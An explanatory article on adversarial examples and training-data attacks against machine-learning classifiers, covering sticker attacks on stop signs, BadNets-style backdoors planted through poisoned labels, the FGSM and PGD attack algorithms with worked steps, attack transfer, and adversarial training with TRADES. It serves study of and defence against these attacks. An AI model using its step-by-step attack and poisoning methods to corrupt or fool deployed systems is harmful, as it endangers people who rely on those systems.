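# Adversarial examples and provenance attacks on machine learning: how training can resist them, and how far that resistance lasts

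## What are adversarial examples and provenance attacks?

Adversarial examples and provenance attacks are two ways to deliberately make a machine-learning model fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a trained model give a wrong or forbidden output. In a provenance attack, the attacker corrupts the model's training, and succeeds because nobody checks where the data, labels or weights came from, or because someone falsifies their origin.

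Both kinds of attack predate the current generation of AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates adversarial inputs against spam filters to 2004. It dates the first known tampering with training data to 2006, when the target was a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

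Defenders can produce either kind of attack during training and teach the model to resist it. Measuring how long that resistance lasts requires separate tests.

### How training works, and where an attacker can interfere

A car might use a program called a classifier to identify road signs in its camera images. The classifier's input is a photograph, stored as a long list of pixel brightnesses. Its output is a probability for each type of sign, and the type with the highest probability is its answer. It calculates these probabilities in a series of steps, using adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them, which set how strongly each step counts towards the next.

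Training sets those weights. The developer collects example photographs and labels each one, for instance as "stop" or "speed limit". The training program runs a photograph through the classifier and computes the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the label. One common loss is about 0.1 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1. The program then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. It adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process over the whole collection many times.

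Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the aim of training as

Θ* = arg min over Θ of Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a photograph, zᵢ its label, F_Θ the classifier with weights Θ, and L the loss. Training aims to minimize the total loss, but finding the best weights is too hard, so in practice it finds good ones. The sum has no term for who took a photograph or whether its label is true, so a false label affects the weights in the same way as a true one.

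After training, the developer checks the classifier's accuracy on photographs kept out of the training set. Many developers save money by handing part of the work to others. Some pay a cloud company to train the model. Others download a model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples.

An attacker therefore has openings at several points:

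- before training, by tampering with photographs, labels or the weights that a developer downloads as a starting point;
- during training, by changing the code, the settings or the weights, which is easiest when an outside company does the job;
- after training, by altering what the camera photographs.

### A stop sign altered after training

The adversarial example belongs to the last of those openings. The developer has trained the classifier honestly, and the attacker never touches the weights.

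In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues made a classifier misread a real stop sign. They trained the classifier on American road signs to 91% accuracy, then computed a pattern of black and white stickers to make it answer "Speed Limit 45". They shaped the stickers to pass for graffiti, and a person would still recognise the stop sign. The classifier gave the false answer in photographs from all 15 combinations of distance and angle tested, between 5 and 40 feet away. It also gave that answer in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video filmed in a moving car.

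These figures come from images that the researchers cropped to the sign by hand. With rougher, partly random cropping, the stickers produced the intended answer about 70% of the time.

The same definition covers language models, where the altered input is text and the attacker may want a forbidden answer rather than a wrong one. Vassilev and colleagues use "jailbreak" for a prompt that bypasses the restrictions on a model's output.

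### A stop sign with a trigger from the training data

Now suppose the developer downloads extra training photographs from an unvetted website. Someone has slipped in pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square stuck on them and labelled those pictures "speed limit". The developer trains the model as usual.

To get a low loss on this collection, the classifier has to output "stop" for ordinary stop signs and "speed limit" for stop signs with the yellow square, so the gradient moves the weights towards doing that. The finished classifier contains a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour learned in training. The yellow square is the backdoor's trigger, the input feature that activates it. The attacker can then use the backdoor by putting a yellow sticker on any stop sign.

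Gu and colleagues built such a classifier from a set of 8,612 American road-sign images. It labelled 90.3% of stop signs bearing the yellow square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary images its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the attack, so a developer who tested it on clean photographs would have had little reason to suspect a problem. They also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the classifier labelled the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

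The attacker in Gu and colleagues' study was a dishonest company that the developer had paid to do the training. The company created the backdoor with altered photographs and labels, which a developer could also download from a tainted source. But someone who only supplies photographs has less power than a trainer. In some of their experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings to make the poisoned training work, which a supplier cannot do.

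A stop sign with a yellow square on it, where the square triggers a backdoor, is also an input altered to get a wrong answer. The two attacks differ in where the weakness comes from. Eykholt and colleagues had to search for a pattern that an untampered classifier happened to get wrong, and had to accept whatever the search produced. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose any trigger, including one that looks ordinary in the street.

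### What "provenance attack" covers

Unlike "adversarial example", "provenance attack" is not a standard term, and the NIST taxonomy has no entry for it in its glossary or index of attacks.

Provenance is roughly a history of where data came from and what happened to it on the way, according to the IBM definition that RAND's *Data Provenance* adopts. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) widens this to a graph of every dataset, piece of software and earlier model that went into a system. It uses "provenance" for the defence against poisoning attacks, as do Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*.

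Other authors attach provenance to different problems:

- *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) deals with a false claim about which data a model learned from. The model may work perfectly well, and the victim is the auditor.
- Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, include attacks that strip watermarks, and with them the evidence of who made an image or text.
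- *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) uses "adversarial provenance" for evidence of data use or content origin that has to hold up against an opponent who disputes it.

From here on, "provenance attack" means, more narrowly, an attack on training that succeeds because someone falsifies the origin of data, labels or weights, or nobody checks it. The closest published treatment is *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which studies sound classifiers and matches each stage of the training pipeline that lacks a digital signature with the attack it allows.

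The definition overlaps with several standard terms, which describe different aspects of the same event.

| Term | What it describes | In the road-sign case |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | What the attacker does to the training data | Adding stop signs with a yellow square and a false label |
| Model poisoning | What the attacker does to the weights | Editing the weights of a model that the developer downloads |
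| Backdoor | What the model ends up with | "Speed limit" whenever the square is present |
| Supply-chain attack | The route the attacker takes | Coming in through a supplier of data, software or models |
| Provenance attack | The missing or false check that lets the attack through | Nobody asked who took the photographs |

Data can be poisoned without a provenance attack. If a trusted employee deliberately mislabels photographs, the data are bad even though the record of where the photographs came from is accurate. Some attacks on training also leave no backdoor. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) also describes indiscriminate poisoning, which makes a model worse on everything, and targeted poisoning, which makes it fail on a few chosen inputs without a trigger.

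### Threat models and budgets

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

In the graffiti sticker attack, the attacker wants the classifier to output "Speed Limit 45", knows all its weights, and can put stickers on the sign but cannot alter the background or the car. Researchers call an attack with full knowledge of the model "white-box". In a "black-box" attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals, and must either send it inputs and watch the answers or prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. The yellow square attack requires almost no knowledge of the model, but the attacker needs access to the training data and later to a real sign. Vassilev and colleagues note that among published attacks, only backdoors need control of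 both the training data and the model's later inputs.

An attack's success rate can change completely when the threat model changes, so a rate measured on a classifier in a laboratory can't be assumed to hold for a car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, took published sticker attacks meant to hide a sign from the software, prepared them on publicly available substitute models, and tested them on four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car, which is a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried over from one model to another. The difference is partly because the cars' systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so the stickers have to work throughout the approach.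 Against certain functions of certain cars, however, the attacks worked every time.

Threat models for adversarial examples usually include a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input under a chosen measure of size. For images, three measures are common: the largest change to any single pixel (ℓ∞), the number of pixels changed (ℓ0), and the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (ℓ2), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

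A greyscale photograph might have 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. One attacker adds a faint haze that shifts every pixel by 8. Another adds a sticker of 20 by 20 pixels that shifts each pixel it covers by 200.

| Measure | Haze | Sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a pixel (ℓ∞) | 8 | 200 |
| Pixels changed (ℓ0) | 10,000 | 400 |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | 800 | 4,000 |

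An attacker can add the haze but not the sticker with a budget of ε = 8 under the first measure, and the sticker but not the haze with a budget of 500 pixels under the second. For attacks on training, the nearest equivalent to this budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker controls.

### Measuring the damage

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 photographs of stop signs right, a clean accuracy of 90%. An attacker then alters all 1,000 within ε = 8, and the classifier gets 540 right, so its robust accuracy is 54%. A better attack with the same budget might push that lower, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure.

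Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. Eykholt and colleagues count only the images that the classifier got right before the attack, so that its ordinary mistakes are not counted as successes. In the example above, if the 540 images classified correctly after the attack all come from the original 900, the attack made the classifier get 360 of them wrong, a success rate of 40%. If the attacker wanted "speed limit" and got it for 270 of the 900 images, the rate is 30%.

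Their experiments show the same distinction. Against a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, their stickers produced the intended "Speed Limit 80" from 12 of 15 camera positions (80%). The classifier still answered "Stop" from two of the other positions. From the last it answered "Keep Right", which counts as a failure for the attacker even though the classifier misread the sign.

Evaluating a backdoor requires at least the model's clean accuracy and the attack's success rate on inputs that carry the trigger. It also requires a control, because a trigger such as a sticker may confuse even a model without a backdoor. In a version of the attack where any wrong answer counted as a success, Gu and colleagues found that stickers cut the accuracy of a network without a backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 1.3%. *Poisoned Acoustics* reports that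 when the attacker's chosen class was rare in the data, the success rate was the same with and without the trigger, so the false labels alone had caused the errors and there was no real backdoor.

### Three tests of lasting robustness

High robust accuracy in a test shows that one version of the model resists one attack at one budget. Lasting robustness must also hold in three other situations.

A model may face types of attack that were not in its training. A classifier that has learned to withstand the faint haze may not have been trained on anything like the sticker, which far exceeds the haze's size limit. A fair test therefore includes measures of size and kinds of change that were not used in training, and for backdoors, other kinds of trigger.

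In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack accordingly. If a developer filters out training photographs with yellow squares, an attacker who knows this will use a different mark. Vassilev and colleagues call for testing against strong adaptive attacks, because a defence that stops only existing attacks may fail as soon as someone studies it.

Developers may also fine-tune the model for new tasks, and each round changes the weights that its robustness depends on. They can check how much robustness remains by measuring robust accuracy or attack success rate before and after. If fine-tuning on Swedish road signs lowered robust accuracy from 54% to 20%, for example, most of the protection would be gone, even if nobody had meant to remove it.

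Gu and colleagues took the backdoored classifier of American signs, kept its early layers, and retrained its last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. For a network that had never been poisoned, accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The early layers of the backdoored network still contained units that responded only to the trigger. So a behaviour from early training can survive later training, at least when the later training leaves the relevant layers unchanged. This does not show that resistance to attack would survive as well as the backdoor did.

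## Why can a small change to an input fool a trained model?

A change too small for a person to see can make a model fail, even when nobody has tampered with its training. Two explanations have the most evidence. First, thousands of tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the model's output. Second, training teaches models to use patterns that predict the right answer but are easy to alter.

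### How researchers found the effect

After the early attacks on spam filters, Biggio and colleagues published a study of attacks on trained classifiers in 2013. Research on deep neural networks, the many-layered classifiers that had recently become the best at recognising images, usually starts from a different paper. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x and searched for the smallest change r that would make a network f output a chosen wrong label l:

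minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r inside the valid range

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for the smallest change to an image that makes a model misclassify it. The search could only approximate that change, but it found a barely visible one for every image tried. In one test, such changes to randomly chosen photographs made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label all of them "ostrich".

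Random changes did far less damage than deliberately chosen ones. On handwritten digits, chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in extremely rare "pockets" scattered among ordinary images, which would explain why they don't turn up by chance.

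### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation. It starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. Each change then raises the score, and the total rise is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs.

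A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so n = 3,072. Let the average weight size be 0.02 and let ε be 8/255, which is the faint haze of 8 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 1. Each value alone moves the score by about 0.0006. Together they move it by

(8/255) × 0.02 × 3,072 ≈ 1.93

If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel out. With weights of equal size, the score would typically move by εm√n, or about 0.035, which is 55 times less than with deliberately chosen signs. Suppose the classifier gives a stop sign a score of 1, which the usual conversion turns into a 73% probability of "stop". Random changes typically shift that probability by about one percentage point, while the chosen changes lower it to 28%.

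The gap widens as images get larger because the movement caused by a chosen change grows with n, while the movement caused by a random change grows only with √n. Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the effect on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. A change of ε = 0.25, which is visible but leaves the digits readable, raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

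Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack computed as if the network were linear should therefore also work on a deep network, even though the network is not linear overall.

### Computing an attack: FGSM and PGD

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker who knows the weights can leave them fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once:

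x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(Θ, x, y))

1. Run the image x through the classifier and compute the loss L against the correct label y.
2. Compute how much the loss would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Keep only the sign of each of these numbers.
4. Brighten each pixel that has a plus sign by ε, and darken each one that has a minus sign by ε.

At ε = 0.25, this single step made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

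The gradient at the original image can be a poor guide further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(Θ, xᵗ, y)) )

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget.
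2. Compute the gradient at the current image xᵗ, and move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Apply the projection Π, which returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original brightness to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose a pixel has an original brightness of 120 and ε is 8, so it may range from 112 to 128. If a step takes it from 127 to 129, the projection sets it back to 128. When ε limits straight-line distance (ℓ2) instead, the projection shrinks the whole change until its length is ε. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer changes the pixels to lower the loss for that answer.

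Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD became a standard test of robustness. Developers also use it in adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated against it as it learns.

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, compared the two methods on a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

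| Budget ε (brightness from 0 to 1) | Robust accuracy under FGSM | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 98.63% | 98.63% |
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% |

The PGD attack took 20 steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.2, while the allowed range at ε = 0.15 is 0.3 wide. A longer run might have done more damage.

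The table also shows the limits of the linear explanation. If the loss rose linearly with the pixel changes, one full-sized FGSM step would be the best attack, and PGD could not beat it. The two methods almost tie at ε = 0.02, but the gap between them grows at larger values. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives more direct evidence. Many networks divide the input space into regions, each with its own linear formula, and the paper reports that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many of these regions, typically more than a path in a random direction does. The linear argument still explains how invisible changes can have a large total effect, but a deep network does not behave like one linear classifier around each image.

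### Predictive but fragile features

The arithmetic also doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the cause lies partly in the data. Training lowers the loss by using any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that people cannot see.

They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

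E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is "non-robust", or fragile. Suppose a faint texture measures +0.01 in photographs of cats and −0.01 in photographs of dogs. It predicts the label perfectly, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.03 can reverse its sign in any photograph. Making a cat's ears look like a dog's would take a much larger change.

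To test whether attacks really alter features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looked wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training photograph they picked a new class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list.
3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to make the classifier output the new class, with a straight-line budget of ε = 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, that is a change of about 2 brightness levels out of 255.
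4. They gave the altered photograph the new class as its label.
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these photographs alone, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

A photograph of a dog, for example, might still look like a dog after the change but be labeled "frog". The experiment was repeated on a nine-class version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, with a budget of 3.

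| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, label of the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the next-class version, a classifier that learned what a person sees would call real dogs "frog" and get nearly everything wrong. The 43.7% must come largely from something in the tiny changes, and that something must also occur in real photographs of frogs. (The result also implies that such changes can serve as poisons in somebody else's training data.)

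In a second, opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier to rebuild the CIFAR-10 photographs so that, as far as possible, only the features this classifier used still predicted the label. They then trained a new classifier on the rebuilt photographs in the ordinary way. Its robust accuracy was about 48% at a perturbation budget of 0.25, against 4.5% for a classifier trained on the original photographs. Ordinary training can therefore produce some robustness if the data lack the fragile features. If the data contain them, improving the network's design or reducing overfitting will not be enough, because using those features correctly solves the task the developer set.

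### Objections and rival explanations

Goh (2019) pointed out a flaw in the random-label version in *Robust Feature Leakage*. An attack towards "frog" may also nudge robust features slightly towards frogs, and nothing in the random labels counteracts that nudge. Goh trained a linear classifier using only robust features and reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. The same method scored 6.81% on the next-class version, which is worse than guessing. The next-class result of 43.7%, though lower, is therefore firmer evidence for fragile features.

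Some attacks do not use such features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed PGD so that each step pushed one network towards a wrong answer while keeping ten other networks' answers right. The resulting images fooled the first network 98.6% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new classifier scored only 2.5% on ordinary photographs, against 23.7% with standard PGD. These attacks apparently exploited quirks of a single network, from which another network could learn nothing useful. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that such "bugs" exist and said they had never meant fragile features to be the only cause. They claimed that removing bugs would not remove adversarial examples, and Nakkiran's result does not contradict that.

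In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later challenged the idea that fragile features tell a model much about the world. They trained models on images containing only fragile features, using methods that learn without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. The models learned little of use from these images, but learned well from robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to training with labels. They also found that the supposedly robust features gave little protection under other training methods and stronger attacks, which weakens the second of Ilyas and colleagues' experiments more than the first.

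The basic finding extends beyond everyday photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelling test on medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes unaltered test images on which adversarially trained models do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary models' errors to fragile features that mislead them even without an attacker.

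Another explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap and each one slightly activates others. By slightly activating many overlapping features, an attacker can produce a large false signal in one. The small effects add up as in the linear explanation, but across the network's internal features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on tiny networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 units. Networks made to represent more features were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the number of features they represented.

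In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness affects superposition, and only with an indirect measure. Their evidence that superposition causes vulnerability therefore comes from the tiny networks. The two accounts can both be true. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelled photographs work as training data because the attacks activate overlapping combinations of useful features. But researchers have not settled on one explanation. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), for instance, attributes the problem to the very high dimension of the set of images that a model assigns to each class.

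### Why an attack on one model often works on another

FGSM and PGD need the model's gradients, which an outsider usually cannot compute. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that attacks made on one network can also fool another, so an outsider may not need the target's gradients. They split a collection of handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Attacks that always fooled the first network raised the second one's error rate to only 5.9%, but enlarging the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel raised it to 43%. Random noise of the same size caused 2.7% errors. A network with a different design, trained on the same half as the first, misclassified 98% of the enlarged attacks.

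An input altered to fool one model can also fool another, which researchers call transfer. Black-box attacks that use a substitute model depend on this. Attackers run projected gradient descent (PGD) on the substitute, whose weights they know, and send the altered inputs to the target.

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) also describes attacking several substitute models at once, which helps when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Adversarial examples can transfer between different types of model. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), earlier work showed transfer among neural networks and four older kinds of classifier, including decision trees.

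Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the transfer of adversarial examples between models to the similar weights that models learn from similar data. An attack need not fit one model exactly, because it only has to move the input far enough in roughly the right direction. They tested a deep network's adversarial examples on a simple linear classifier, and when both models were wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

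Measurements of decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model's answer changes, are consistent with this explanation. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) cites a finding that two models' boundaries are, on average, closer to each other than inputs are to either boundary. If an image is 10 units from one model's boundary and the other model's boundary is 2 units farther in the same direction, moving the image 13 units that way changes both models' answers.

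Ilyas and colleagues attribute the shared weakness to fragile features that different networks have in common. They trained five network designs on the next-class photographs made with one network. The designs that learned most from those photographs were also fooled most often by the first network's attacks. Nakkiran's attacks fit this pattern too. A new classifier learned almost nothing from them, and they produced the intended wrong answer on a fresh network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard PGD.

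Transfer is less reliable than a direct attack, and its success depends heavily on the substitute model. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier that was 87.3% accurate on ordinary photographs. Seven steps of PGD computed on its own weights lowered its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack lowered it to 64.2% when computed on a separately trained copy, and only to 86.0% when computed on a copy without adversarial training.

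More recent studies also find that how well an attack transfers from one model to another depends on how the two are related. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), plain PGD transferred weakly between ordinary classifiers but better among adversarially trained ones, even when their designs differed. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that one attack benefited most when the two detectors shared an underlying network design, and another when they shared pretraining and training data. When a developer fine-tunes a public model, attackers can download the same model and may therefore have a good substitute.

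Altered inputs that transfer between models in the laboratory may not work against a complete product, as Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial cars showed. But an attacker can try many and needs only one to work, so keeping a model's weights secret is a weak defence on its own.

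## How does training on adversarial examples work, and how much robustness has it bought?

In adversarial training, the training program alters each photograph to fool the model before the model learns from it. The model must then classify the altered photographs correctly, so it gains little from relying on fragile features that an attacker can reverse. On CIFAR-10, against attacks that may shift each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255, ordinary training gives a robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked images) of zero. The first successful version of adversarial training raised that to about 44%, and the best published network reaches about 74%.

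### The objective

Ordinary training minimises the loss on photographs as they are. Mądry and colleagues minimise it on the worst version of each photograph that an attacker could make:

min over Θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(Θ, x + δ, y) ]

- x is a photograph and y its correct label.
- δ is a change to the pixels, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. With ε = 8/255, S contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than 8 levels.
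- L is the loss of the model with weights Θ on the altered photograph x + δ.
- "max over δ" is the attacker's part, which is to find the allowed change with the highest loss.
- E is the average over all photographs the model might meet. In practice, developers use the average over the training set.
- "min over Θ" is the developer's part, which is to find weights that keep this average low.

Suppose an attacker could change a photograph of a frog in only three ways, and the model's losses on the changed versions were 0.1, 0.4 and 2.3. Adversarial training would adjust the model to reduce the highest loss, 2.3, whereas ordinary training would use only the original photograph.

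If the maximum loss is small for a photograph, no allowed change can fool the model on it. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. A low training loss is therefore evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and seven PGD steps of 2 levels each. One training step goes as follows:

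1. Draw a batch of photographs with their labels, for instance 128 of them.
2. Move each photograph to a random point within the budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run seven steps of PGD on every photograph, so that the loss rises.
4. Hold the altered photographs fixed and compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, using the original, correct labels.
5. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, then discard the altered photographs.

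When the same photograph comes up again, the weights have changed, so the program has to attack it afresh.

Step 4 treats the altered photographs as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but the loss on altered photographs fell steadily in the team's experiments.

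Running the attack during training takes a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures it in forward passes, each a single run of a photograph through the network. An ordinary training step takes about three, one to compute the loss and the equivalent of two to compute the gradient. Each PGD step adds about two more. By this count, the seven-step recipe above takes 14 + 3 = 17 forward passes, nearly six times as many as ordinary training. The paper's own recipe, which has ten PGD steps and a more elaborate loss, takes 27, or nine times as many.

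Adversarial training also requires a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned to give the same answer for every image, although they could learn the task with ordinary training. Their best CIFAR-10 network had layers ten times wider than those of the standard design. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered photographs and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on unaltered photographs.

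RobustBench, a public leaderboard that retests published models with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack, lists a network from their study at 44.04% accuracy under those attacks.

### TRADES and the price in accuracy

Robustness cost that network about eight points of ordinary accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a training loss that lets the developer choose how much to pay. They start by splitting the errors a model makes under attack into two parts:

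robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across a decision boundary. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 photographs right without an attack and 540 right under the strongest possible attack, its natural error is 10%, its boundary error is 36%, and its robust error, the sum of the two, is 46%.

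Their loss, called TRADES, has a term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the model's output on the original photograph, and f(x′) is its output on an altered version within the budget. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second term compares the two outputs without using the label. The factor 1/λ sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose a model with two classes gives a stop sign a 90% probability of "stop", and an attack lowers that to 40%. The first term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. For the second term, developers often use the KL divergence, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes. It is zero when two sets of probabilities agree, and here it is

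0.9 · ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ 0.55

Raising 1/λ from 1 to 6 raises the total loss from about 0.66 to about 3.4. Nearly all of the larger loss comes from the attack, so training mostly reduces the disagreement between the two outputs.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with different settings and tested it with 20 steps of PGD:

| 1/λ | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Robust accuracy |
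|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Ordinary accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of settings on handwritten digits, an easier task. With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network under the same attack.

Researchers disagree about whether making a classifier robust has to reduce its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial task in which it must. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε and label the strips alternately negative and positive. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker who can move a point by ε can push any point into the next strip, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. No classifier has a lower robust error on this task than one that labels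 every point positive, but that classifier is wrong half the time even without an attack, which is no better than guessing.

The example works because the two classes lie within ε of each other everywhere. If every photograph of a cat differed from every photograph of a dog by more than 16 levels (twice the budget) in at least one pixel value, no changes within the budget could make a cat photograph and a dog photograph identical, and a perfect classifier could be both accurate and robust. In practice, robustness may still reduce accuracy, because a model that gives up fragile features loses patterns that predict the label and has to make up for them with features that are harder to learn.

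More data can reduce the drop in ordinary accuracy. The second term of TRADES needs no labels, so a developer can add unlabelled photographs. RobustBench lists a 2019 network trained with extra unlabelled data at 89.69% ordinary and 59.53% robust accuracy, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for the TRADES network of the same year. Developers can also combine an accurate network with a robust one. The most robust such pair on the leaderboard has 95.19% ordinary and 69.71% robust accuracy.

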